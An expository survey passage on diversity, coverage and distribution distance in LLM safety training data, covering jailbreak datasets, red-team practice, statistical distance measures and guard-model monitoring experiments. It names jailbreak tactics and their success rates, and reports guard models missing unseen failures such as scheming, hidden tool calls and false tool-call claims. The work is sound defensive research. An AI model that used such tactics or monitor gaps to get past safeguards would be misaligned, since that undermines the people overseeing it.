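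The four parts of WildJailbreak form a grid, and the researchers tested the effect of leaving some of them out. They trained Llama 2 7B on different parts of the dataset, together with general instruction data from which they had removed refusals. The table gives results in percent. HarmBench is a benchmark of harmful requests, used here in their direct form, and "Do Anything Now" is a family of human-written jailbreak templates.

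| Safety data | Attack success: HarmBench | Attack success: WildJailbreak test | Attack success: "Do Anything Now" | Refusals of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 0.8 |
| Direct requests only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 |
| Jailbreak-style prompts only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 36.7 | 54.4 |
| All four parts | 3.1 | 1.7 | 14.0 | 1.6 |

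The empty cells predicted where the model would do badly. Without jailbreaks in the data, most jailbreaks still worked, and without harmless examples, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks. But the model could still improve in an empty cell. Training on direct requests alone reduced the success of "Do Anything Now" from 66.0% to 43.7%. Adding harmless prompts to the harmful ones reduced it from 36.7% to 14.0%, which a count of harmful cells would not have predicted.

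Models can also write harmful requests from scratch, which makes it easy to balance the categories. *ClearHarm* used a model to propose types of harm and write examples of each, with a constant mix of grammatical structures and no requests that could have an innocent use. The resulting 179 prompts are enough for a test but not for training. Many jailbreaks that looked very effective on older datasets were much less useful for extracting the harmful information requested in these prompts. The older datasets therefore seem to contain many requests that are only arguably harmful, and a model could do well on them without learning to refuse the worst requests. One weakness of this method is that it covers only the categories the writing model proposes.

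Automated search tests each attack on a target model and keeps the ones that work. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) searches a grid of attack styles and risk categories, and improved coverage of that grid by about 28% over earlier methods. Such a search can fill cells that human attackers neglect, but it is not designed to find attacks outside the grid.

Hu and colleagues found that increasing coverage can also reduce variety. In English, their basic attacker covered nine of the 14 policies on Llama 3.1 8B. After they trained the attacker on its own successes, it covered 13, but the average number of distinct topics per policy fell from 196 to 182 and the prompts were less like real users' prompts. Another version found 346 topics per policy but covered only 12 policies.

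They then fine-tuned the target to refuse the successful attacks, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the basic attacker's average success rate had fallen only from 21.1% to 13.7%. For an attacker that they retrained against each new version of the target, the rate fell from 48.4% to 39.4%. Training on successful attacks helped, but many other requests under the same broad policies still worked. Having examples in a cell is therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse everything in it.

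### Reused prompts and inherited categories

Developers often combine new prompts with old ones. For the open model K2, six annotators wrote about 1,200 direct harmful requests across more than 120 categories, or about ten per category, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). The developers adapted the categories from an earlier taxonomy and added public datasets, including 1,960 English prompts from HarmfulQA and 10,166 entries from ToxicChat.

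In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or use red-team datasets. Ten of them reused existing datasets, sometimes because little else was available or to make their results comparable with earlier papers. They usually inherited the definitions of harm along with the prompts, and rarely challenged those definitions. One interviewee considered a dataset representative because it had examples from every category of a published taxonomy, which is a form of grid coverage that uses categories chosen by someone else.

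The interviewees also described problems within the categories. One said that most of the harmful actions in BeaverTails, a popular dataset with 14 harm categories, were rewordings of one another. Another had a similar complaint about AdvBench, a standard source of harmful instructions. A third removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench because the labels did not match his understanding of a copyright violation. Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked only on single-turn attacks, and none had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. Only three worked in industry, so the interviews cover public datasets better than the private datasets at large AI companies.

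Test results are hard to interpret when the training and test data share a source. WildJailbreak is now a standard test as well as a training set. For example, *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) tests a defense on WildJailbreak's 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless evaluation prompts. The defense involves no further training, so this is a fair test of it. But for a model trained on WildJailbreak, the test prompts use the same collection of tactics and come from the same pipeline as the training data.

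In the table above, training on all four parts reduced attack success from 71.0% to 1.7% on WildJailbreak's own test prompts, but only from 66.0% to 14.0% on the "Do Anything Now" templates, which come from outside the dataset. The two rates were similar before training, but afterward the rate on the templates was about eight times as high.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a larger gap in guard models. Young tested ten of them on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's fell by only 6.5 percentage points. Young suggests that some guard models may have trained on the public prompts. But the new prompts also used different kinds of attack, such as presenting a harmful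 request as business or academic research, so they may have been harder, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

A developer can check for overlap between the training and test data by measuring the radius coverage of the test set at a very small radius. If most test requests have a near copy in the training data, a good result may mostly reflect memorization. Using more of the available datasets would also help. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a systematic review of open safety datasets, found that developers and popular benchmarks used only a small fraction of them.

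### A representative set that the builders never see

The most demanding standard for a test set comes from work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who must show that an AI assistant will not help novices cause large-scale harm. The method builds on the five steps in the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and a red team tries to get the assistant to answer them, using any wording it likes. The developer measures how long this takes and uses that time to estimate the risk of releasing the assistant.

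If the requests omit an easy route to harm, the estimate will be too low. The safety case therefore includes an explicit claim that the requests represent what malicious users would ask. There may be too many routes to list, so Clymer and colleagues allow a smaller set that includes requests for each stage of causing the harm. The share of requests at each stage should match what a malicious user would send. The developer can estimate these shares from expert advice and from studies of how much AI helps people with such tasks.

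These proportions can change the result greatly. Suppose 70% of a malicious user's requests concern one stage and 10% concern each of three others. If the safeguards fail on 40% of requests at the main stage and on none elsewhere, a set with the same proportions gives a failure rate of 28%. A set divided equally among the stages gives 10%, although both sets cover the whole grid.

Clymer and colleagues would also withhold the requests, and the process for generating them, from the team that builds the safeguards. Otherwise the team could fit the safeguards to the test, even unintentionally, and the result would be weak evidence of how the safeguards handle other requests. Withholding the process matters because a team that knows its templates and categories can generate close copies of the test requests without seeing them.

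Builders who want to use radius coverage to choose training data need a sample of target requests, but they cannot use the withheld one. A reasonable solution is to draw two samples independently, give one to the builders, and keep the other for the final test. Both samples would still depend on the experts' assumptions about who will misuse the model and how. In the example safety case, expert judgment is the only evidence offered that the requests are representative.

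## Measuring the distance from training data to deployment traffic

Radius coverage scores each target request as covered or uncovered, while a distribution distance compares two whole collections of texts and gives a single number for how much they differ. A developer can calculate this distance from a sample of training requests and a sample of deployment traffic, without a list of categories or labels showing which requests are harmful. If the two samples are close, the developer hopes the model will behave about as well in deployment as it does on held-out examples.

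### Distances between collections

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) comes from statistical tests of whether two samples have the same source. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, average a function f over each collection and look for the f that makes the two averages differ most. The MMD is that largest difference. If the candidates are smooth functions built from a similarity function k, a formula replaces the search:

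MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

Here x and x′ are random training requests, y and y′ are random requests from the traffic, and E is the average. Suppose the training requests all concern weapons, while half of the traffic concerns weapons and half concerns poisons. Let two requests have a similarity of 1 if they share a topic and 0 otherwise. The three averages are then 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so MMD² is 1 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the MMD is about 0.71.

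The choice of k determines which differences the MMD detects. If k is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the MMD compares only the average directions of the two collections, and very different collections can have the same average. With a Gaussian k, which falls off smoothly as two embeddings move apart, the MMD is zero only if the distributions are identical. The developer still has to choose how quickly k falls off.

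A developer can use the same calculation to find where the collections differ. For any request, they can subtract its average similarity to the training data from its average similarity to the traffic. The difference is high for requests that are common in the traffic and rare in training, so the highest-scoring requests are candidates for new training examples. Up to sign and scale, this difference is what Gretton and colleagues call the witness function.

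The Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, is the least work it takes to turn one collection into the other. If training example i makes up a share aᵢ of its collection and request j makes up a share bⱼ of the traffic, then

W = min Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, with Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ = aᵢ and Σᵢ Tᵢⱼ = bⱼ

where Tᵢⱼ ≥ 0 is the amount moved from i to j and Cᵢⱼ is the cost of moving one unit, usually a distance between embeddings. In the weapons example, half of the mass has to move to poisons. At a cost of 1 per unit the distance is 0.5, and at a cost of 2 it is 1.

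*MAUVE* (2021) introduced a score for comparing text written by models with text written by people. A developer embeds both collections, clusters all the texts together, and calculates the fraction of each collection that falls in each cluster. These fractions form two distributions, P and Q, which the developer combines into mixtures R = tP + (1 − t)Q for values of t between 0 and 1. For each mixture, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖R) = Σ P log(P/R) measures how poorly R describes P, and KL(Q‖R) does the same for Q. The MAUVE score is the area under the curve obtained by plotting exp(−c·KL(P‖R)) against exp(−c·KL(Q‖R)), where c is a positive constant.

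MAUVE measures similarity rather than distance, so identical collections score 1. The lowest possible score depends on the scaling factor c. Two collections with no cluster in common score about 0.004 when c is 5 but about 0.17 when c is 2, so scores computed with different values of c are not comparable.

### Distances for single requests

A developer can also measure how far one request lies from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance of a request with embedding z is

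d = √( (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) )

where μ is the average training embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the training embeddings vary in each direction. An offset of 0.3 counts as 3 in a direction where the training embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.1, but only as 0.6 where the standard deviation is 0.5. The formula treats the training data as one cloud. If the data forms two separate clusters, a request in the empty space between them can look typical.

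Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens it is

exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. A request in cipher usually has a high perplexity, but a fluent role-play request for the same thing may have a low one. Perplexity measures distance from the training data only if the model has learned that data. With a general model, it measures how unusual the text is compared with ordinary writing. The next section discusses the MOOD benchmark, which tests distance-based detectors.

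### A bound on the error in deployment

A small distance is reassuring only if it limits how badly the model can do. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound of this kind for classifiers with two possible answers, such as "refuse" and "comply". Let S be the training distribution, T the traffic, and H the set of classifiers that training could produce. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h in H satisfies

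error on T ≤ error on S + ½ d(S, T) + 4 √( (2v log 2m + log(2/δ)) / m ) + λ

The error on S is the share of wrong answers on the training distribution, which a developer can estimate with held-out examples.

The divergence d(S, T) is twice the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on S and how often it disagrees on T. For example, one rule might refuse harmful requests and another might refuse any mention of weapons. If they agree on all the training data but disagree on 20% of the traffic, the divergence is at least 0.4 and adds at least 0.2 to the bound. The term therefore grows when rules that fit the same refusal data disagree on more of the traffic.

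Estimating the divergence doesn't require harm labels. A developer trains a separate classifier to distinguish training requests from deployment traffic. If the best classifier from a suitable class has error rate r, the estimated divergence is 2(1 − 2r). This is 0 when the classifier can only guess (r = 0.5) and 1.6 when it is wrong 10% of the time, which already puts the bound on the model's error above 80%. Real and synthetic prompts are often easy to tell apart, so the bound may be useless even for a model that does well.

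The square root term corrects for estimating the divergence from only m requests from each source. The number v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier on embeddings of 99 numbers, v is 100. At 95% confidence, the correction is about 1.8 with 10,000 requests from each source, which is larger than the maximum possible error rate of 1. With a million requests from each source, it is about 0.22. A large language model is far more flexible than a linear classifier, so the guarantee would require even more data.

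The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is large when the two distributions require different answers. Suppose the training data and the traffic contain exactly the same requests, but the correct answer differs for 30% of them because the developer has changed its policy. Every classifier gets each request in that 30% wrong on either the training data or the traffic, so λ is at least 0.3 even though every distance between the two sets of requests is zero.

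A developer can't calculate λ without knowing the correct answers for the traffic. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that such terms usually require at least some labelled target data. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes a related bound that uses the disagreement between the best classifier for S and the best classifier for T, but finding the best classifier for T also takes labels. Users of these bounds generally have to assume the term is small. This assumption may be reasonable for a request and its translation, which should usually get the same answer. It is riskier for requests about computer security, where the right answer can depend on who is asking.

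A developer can label a small random sample of traffic and use it both to check λ roughly and to train the model. Ben-David and colleagues show that if training gives weight α to the error on labelled traffic and 1 − α to the error on S, the weighted error differs from the error on T by at most (1 − α)(½ d(S, T) + λ). Setting α to one half therefore halves the effect of both terms, although a small labelled sample brings more random error.

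The distance sets only an upper limit on the error, so the error can be small even when the distance is large. Some training data has transferred well to very different tests, as a later section describes.

### Why a small distance can hide a new attack

Suppose a share e of the traffic is a new kind of request with distribution N, while the rest matches the training distribution P. The traffic as a whole has the distribution Q = (1 − e)P + eN. For any function f, its average over Q differs from its average over P by e times the difference between its averages over N and P. The MMD is the largest such difference, so

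MMD(P, Q) = e · MMD(P, N)

In the weapons example, e is 0.5 and MMD(P, N) is √2, the largest possible value for similarities between 0 and 1. If poisons make up 0.1% of the traffic, the MMD falls from 0.71 to 0.0014, which sampling noise would hide. If random pairs of training requests have an average similarity of 0.5, the basic estimate from two samples of 10,000 each is typically about 0.01 even when both samples come from the same source.

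Yet the training data may contain nothing like the new requests, and the model may answer every one of them harmfully. A service with ten million requests a day would receive 10,000 of them.

Other distances have the same weakness. Gretton and colleagues place the earth mover's distance in the same family as the MMD, and the argument applies to the whole family. The MAUVE score can't fall below (1 − e)^c, which is 0.995 when e is 0.001 and c is 5. Radius coverage would fall only to 99.9%. The divergence term in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues rises by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is correct for average error, since failing on 0.1% of requests raises it by only 0.1 points, but average error is the wrong quantity for judging a rare and serious harm.

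Comparing only harmful requests makes the new kind easier to see. If 1% of the traffic is harmful and includes all of the new kind, the new requests make up 10% of harmful traffic, and the MMD in the example rises to 0.14. Someone must first label the harmful requests, and a classifier used for this may miss the unfamiliar ones. A developer can also read the individual requests farthest from the training data instead of averaging over them.

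A sample of deployment traffic has to contain a new kind of request to reveal it. A calculation in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) implies that a sample needs 2,995 independent draws to have a 95% chance of including at least one request of a kind that makes up 0.1% of traffic. Real requests are often not independent, since one user may send many versions of the same prompt. If requests come in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 3.4 to get the effective sample size.

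Distances also reflect differences unrelated to safety. Users make typing errors and paste in long documents, while synthetic prompts tend to be short and tidy. These differences can produce a large MMD between two sets of requests that a model would treat the same way.

### Benchmarks compared with real use

Kaur used several of these measures to compare the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M. These benchmarks are mainly test sets, but developers also train on such prompts. Kaur represented the texts as weighted word counts and as embeddings.

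Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by word counts and 0.19 by embeddings, but their average similarity to real queries was only 0.057 and 0.055. This shows that the benchmarks are much narrower than real use, but not that they lie outside it. Cooking questions drawn from the real queries would probably also be more similar to one another than to the other queries.

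Kaur also calculated the MMD and a version of the Wasserstein distance that averages over one-dimensional projections of the data. The distances between benchmarks ranged from 0.014 to 0.022, and those between benchmarks and real queries from 0.014 to 0.020. The two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from real queries. If a model refuses the requests in both, its developer has tested two narrow regions and can't treat the matching results as evidence of how the model handles other requests.

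Kaur warns that these results do not apply to hostile traffic. LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly contains ordinary use, so a set of attacks could lie far from it and still closely resemble what real attackers send, as its designers intend. Measuring how far the set is from real attacks would require a large collection of them, and Kaur knows of no public one. Kaur considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks.

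### Distances between training sets

Experiments are easier when both collections are training sets, because researchers control both. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested how well safety training survives later fine-tuning. They trained Llama-2-7B on basic instruction data along with refusals and other safe answers to BeaverTails prompts. For each later task, they selected the safety examples most similar to the task data, the least similar, or a random set, using a model's internal activity to measure similarity. They then fine-tuned each model on the task and tested it with harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for models trained on 5,000 safety examples.

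| Later fine-tuning | Most similar safety data | Random safety data | Least similar safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (average over tasks) | 7.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Alpaca, general instructions | 44.7 | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Alpaca with safety examples mixed in | 27.7 | 23.0 | 17.3 |
| SAMSum, summaries of chats | 39.0 | 36.7 | 35.7 |
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 67.0 | 66.7 | 69.7 |

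The models were almost equally safe at first, but they usually lost more safety in later fine-tuning when the new data resembled their safety training data. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that similar data makes the model overfit to a narrow range of examples. The gap reached 10.3 percentage points on Alpaca with safety examples mixed in, but most gaps were smaller, and the order reversed when the later data consisted of harmful examples. The test has only about 300 prompts, so a five-point gap in a single row could easily be chance. The consistent direction across most rows is better evidence. With Llama-2-13B, however, the models trained on the most similar data were already less safe before the later fine-tuning (16.7% against 10.3%), so similarity can't explain the whole gap there.

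This result is consistent with the idea that safety data should resemble deployment traffic, because hostile users send requests to a finished model, whereas later fine-tuning changes the model itself. But it means that a developer who plans further training can't simply minimize every distance.

A common defense is to mix the original safety data into the later training. Developers rarely release that data, so *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) used substitutes written by the finished model. The model generated harmful requests and answered them. The researchers filtered the requests and replaced unsafe answers with safe ones. They used MAUVE to compare the substitutes with the original data for OLMo2, an open model whose safety data is public. They also fine-tuned the model on five ordinary tasks, with safety data making up 10% of the examples, and measured the share of harmful answers.

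| Safety data mixed in | MAUVE, requests | MAUVE, answers | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.95 |
| AEGIS | 0.316 | 0.219 | 2.53 |
| BeaverTails | 0.309 | 0.265 | 14.01 |
| GR-SAP | 0.455 | 0.646 | 0.50 |
| Original data | – | – | 0.60 |

The substitute data was closest to the original and worked about as well. But MAUVE did not predict the difference between the two public datasets. AEGIS and BeaverTails had almost the same score for requests, and BeaverTails scored slightly higher for answers, yet training on BeaverTails led to more than five times as many harmful answers as training on AEGIS. All four scores are fairly close to 0.17, the lowest possible score at the scaling factor of 2 that Fang and colleagues used.

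This is probably because embeddings mostly capture an answer's topic, while safety depends on whether the answer complies with the request. In a test with Llama 3, 5.91% of answers were harmful with the unfiltered substitutes, close to the 6.28% without safety data. Filtering the requests by perplexity, duplication and topic left the rate nearly unchanged at 5.99%. Also replacing the unsafe answers reduced it to 0.58%.

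In Fang and colleagues' formula, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original dataset and a substitute equals the divergence between their requests plus the average divergence between their answers to the same request. A developer who compares only the requests therefore doesn't measure how the answers differ.

A distance can also serve as a training objective. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) uses optimal transport, the calculation behind the Wasserstein distance, to remove harmful examples from a fine-tuning dataset. The method gives each example a weight and adjusts the weights to minimize

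(1 − a) · W(weighted data, safe reference) − a · W(weighted data, harmful reference)

with a set to 0.5. This pulls the dataset toward the safe reference and pushes it away from the harmful one. The developer keeps the 80% of examples with the largest weights and trains on them, giving more influence to those with larger weights.

In the main experiment, 10% of the 5,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful. The safe reference contained 50 examples from the same task, and the harmful reference contained 5,000 from BeaverTails. On one general instruction dataset, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a harmfulness score of 0.426 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.197 with the method. The score was 0.224 with pulling alone and 0.441 with pushing alone.

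The result depended heavily on the safe reference. When the researchers replaced the 50 task examples with general safe examples from BeaverTails, the score rose to 0.543, worse than with no selection, possibly because the safe and harmful references then covered similar topics, so moving toward one also meant moving toward the other. The harmful training examples and harmful test requests came from the same red-team collection, so the method may do less well on other kinds of harmful data.

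### Obtaining a sample of the traffic

A developer with an earlier model in service can sample its conversations, but a new developer has to use public collections of conversations or guess. Sampled conversations come from past users, so the developer has to assume that new users will behave in roughly the same way.

The simulated deployment that Williams and colleagues tested at OpenAI shows what such a sample can do. It has five steps:

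1. Draw a uniform sample of user messages from recent conversations. Keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Run an automated audit of the answers to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind and measure its rate in the simulated answers. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same grading prompts to real conversations and compare the rates.

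Each simulation covers only one new answer, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model, including attackers who adapt to it over several turns. The ChatGPT sample also left out business customers, developers using OpenAI's API, and conversations with attached files.

Among misbehaviors whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. The 92% reported earlier covers only the categories that the older prompt sets also measured. Over 60 combinations of misbehavior and release, the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, but the one described earlier was off by a factor of 21.

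The correlation is high partly because some misbehaviors are always much more common than others. A simpler forecast assumes that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was no better overall. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The simulation is therefore most useful for detecting large changes, which are what a developer most needs to know about after changing the safety data.

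Williams and colleagues also tested whether the source of the conversations matters, using 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. With WildChat, the simulation picked the safer of two models 63.9% of the time. Forecasts were more accurate when the sample was closer to the real traffic, but old public data still helped. This is more direct evidence of how much a traffic shift matters than an embedding distance is, because it measures the effect on the model's behavior.

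The simulation needs the trained model, but a developer can use it before release to test a forecast made from the training data. The developer writes down the predicted change Δ, trains the model, and has both the old and the new model answer the same sampled conversations, so that changes in the traffic don't affect the comparison.

Rare failures remain hard to detect. In the GPT-5.4 study, the audit of about 700,000 real conversations was designed to find new kinds of misbehavior that occur in at least 0.003% of them, on the assumption that the auditor would notice any kind that appeared ten times. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. They suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to produce failures and then correcting the estimated rates. Even this would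 miss a failure that depends on a new ability, such as using a new tool, if the old conversations never prompt the model to use it.

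## Experiments that vary the safety data and test on unseen requests

Measures of diversity, coverage and distance are useful for forecasting only if changing them changes how the trained model behaves. Researchers can test this by building several versions of a safety dataset, training a copy of the same model on each, and testing the copies on kinds of request absent from every version. To test the effect of diversity fairly, they must also keep the number of examples and the quality of the answers constant. Few experiments meet all these conditions, and their results differ on how much diversity matters.

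### Topics and attack styles in Egida

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) found in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* that variety mattered less than quantity. They built Egida, a dataset whose training and test prompts differ in both topic and attack style. They took 2,949 harmful requests from nine public datasets, labelled them by hand with 27 topics, and rewrote them in 20 jailbreak styles, 18 from earlier work and two they produced with a language model.

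The training prompts cover six broad groups of topics and 11 attack styles. The test prompts cover three other groups (illegal weapons and substances, non-violent crimes, and health) and the nine remaining styles. The training and test styles aren't fully separate, because two training styles and one test style are variants of ReNeLLM, a method that rewords a request and places it inside another task.

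The researchers used DPO on four chat models, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 and the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5. For each model, they found the training prompts it answered harmfully. They paired each harmful answer (rejected) with a safe answer from an unrelated model (chosen), which gave between 2,153 and 6,410 pairs per model. A guard model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the test answers. It agreed with human labels about 78% of the time, slightly more often than the human labellers agreed with one another.

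Training on all the pairs lowered attack success on the unseen topics and styles by 10 to 30 percentage points. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen-2.5-7B, which improved steadily as the data grew.

To test the effect of variety, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues trained on one, two, four or six groups of topics, and on one, two, four, eight or 12 styles (apparently counting the plain wording as a style). More variety lowered attack success in some cases, but not significantly, and the number of examples had a stronger effect. They conclude that variety helps but is not essential. They call the training subsets controlled but do not give their sizes in the main text, so it is hard to tell how well the comparison separates the effect of variety from that of quantity.

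Over-refusal depended heavily on the model. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look toxic, Llama-3.1-70B refused more than 20% after training on nearly 4,000 pairs, while the other three models changed little. The researchers also trained two of the models on larger sets. With 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the main OR-Bench set and 70% of its hard subset, while Qwen-2.5-72B remained stable even with 100,000. A forecast based only on the data would have missed this difference. The larger sets included prompts from other datasets, so the rise in Llama's refusals may not be due to size alone.

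### Wording, intent and tactics in TRIDENT

In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a clearer benefit from variety. They varied the wording of the requests, the harm that the user intends, and the jailbreak tactic. To make the first dataset, TRIDENT-CORE, they had an uncensored model invent scenarios in 14 categories of harm, invent people who might appear in them, and write harmful requests in those people's voices. For the second, TRIDENT-EDGE, they rewrote requests using six jailbreak methods, including ciphers, the past tense and translation into less common languages.

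In the main comparison, the base model Llama-3.1-8B was trained on 3,000 examples from either TRIDENT-EDGE or one of six existing datasets. Attack success was the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini gave the highest score on a five-point harm scale. Averaged over seven tests, it was 38% before safety training, 7.3% after training on TRIDENT-EDGE, and 10.4% after training on WildJailbreak, the best of the existing datasets.

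The datasets were the same size, but their answers differed in quality. Wu and colleagues wrote new answers for four of the six existing datasets, including WildJailbreak, with the same method they used for TRIDENT. HH-RLHF and Safe-RLHF kept their original answers, and models trained on them had the highest attack success rates, at 32% and 19%. The rates for the four datasets with new answers ranged from 10% to 17%. Some of the apparent effect of more varied requests may therefore come from better answers.

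Several of the tests also gave TRIDENT-EDGE an advantage. One consisted of its own prompts, and two others used the past tense or personas, which are among its six methods. On the three public tests without these overlaps, TRIDENT-EDGE did better than WildJailbreak on HarmBench (2% against 9%) but slightly worse on StrongREJECT (9% against 7%) and on SC-Safety, a Chinese test (8% against 6%).

TRIDENT-EDGE also had an advantage because it included only jailbreaks that had worked on Llama-3.1-8B, the model that the researchers later trained. This can't fully explain its better results, because it also did better than WildJailbreak on two other models. On StrongREJECT, the attack success rate for Gemma-7B was 18% with TRIDENT-EDGE and 49% with WildJailbreak. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 8% and 15%.

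Wu and colleagues also varied each dimension separately. For wording, they compared an ordinary sample of TRIDENT-CORE with two less varied sets of the same size. In one, a model had rewritten the requests in simpler vocabulary while keeping their intent. The other contained the requests with the most similar wording. Average attack success was 12% with the ordinary sample and 19% with each of the less varied sets. The rewritten set is better evidence of the effect of wording, because choosing requests with similar wording probably narrows their topics too.

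The experiment on intent compared a model trained on two of the 14 categories with a model trained on all 14. Both models became safer in every category. The model trained on two categories did slightly better in those two and worse in the other 12. All the test requests came from TRIDENT-CORE, so the experiment tested new categories of harm but not new authors or styles.

They varied the tactics by rewriting the same requests in the past tense, with ReNeLLM, or with the mixture of methods in TRIDENT-EDGE. The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, on four of the tests.

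| Training set | XSTest, past tense | AdvBench, personas | "Do Anything Now" | JailbreakV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 44 | 49 | 45 |
| Past tense only | 12 | 49 | 30 | 28 |
| ReNeLLM only | 20 | 36 | 26 | 24 |
| Mixture of six methods | 3 | 9 | 20 | 19 |

Training on one tactic often protected the model against others. Past-tense examples reduced the success of "Do Anything Now" prompts from 49% to 30%, but did not help against personas. The mixture did best on every test in the table. Its largest advantage was on the persona test, where it was the only training set that contained the tactic. On the last two tests, it beat ReNeLLM by only five or six points.

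Training on the mixture even worked better on past-tense requests than training only on past-tense requests. Variety may be the reason, but the mixture also contained only jailbreaks that had worked on the base model, and Wu and colleagues don't describe such a filter for the single-tactic sets. Harder examples might have improved the results even without more variety.

### Guard models and unseen failures in MOOD

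Developers train safety models on large, often private datasets, so it is hard to find a failure that was absent from a finished model's training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a deliberately restricted dataset. Their benchmark, MOOD, has 85,164 training conversations, each labeled safe or unsafe, and test sets for seven kinds of failure that they kept out of the training data.

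Four of the test sets contain unusual prompts: jailbreaks, false claims about tool calls, hidden tool calls, and requests for code that the assistant answers with insecure code. The other three pair ordinary prompts with unusual answers, in which the assistant schemes, flatters the user excessively, or tries to control them. To check whether these failures had leaked into the training data, the researchers had a language model search samples of it for each one. The model found few matches, and most of those they examined were false positives.

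The main measure is recall, the share of bad conversations that the guard model flags. The researchers set the threshold so that the model flags 1% of safe conversations from the same source as the training data. With Gemma 2 9B as the base, recall was 90.8% on familiar unsafe conversations but averaged 31.3% on the seven unseen failures. A forecast based on held-out familiar examples would have been far too high for the unseen failures.

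Feng and colleagues then asked whether more varied training data would help. A new kind of failure might help only because it closely resembles the test, so they compared two ways of using the same additional data. To test on scheming, for example, they trained six guard models, each on the original data plus one of the other six failures, and counted a conversation as caught if at least one model flagged it (the "union"). They also trained a single "all-but-one" model on the original data plus all six failures. If the gain came only from one failure that resembles scheming, the union should show it too. If the single model does better than the union, combining the failures has probably taught it something more general.

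The table gives recall in percent for Gemma 2 9B.

| Unseen failure | Original data only | Union of six models | One model with all six others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| False claims about tool calls | 0.6 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
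| Controlling the user | 82.7 | 90.7 | 88.5 |

Much of the improvement came from training on similar failures. Training on hidden tool calls alone raised recall on false claims about tool calls from 0.6% to 28.4%, which accounts for the full recall from training on the combined data. Combining the data helped most with scheming and hidden tool calls, and barely helped with insecure code, which resembles none of the other failures.

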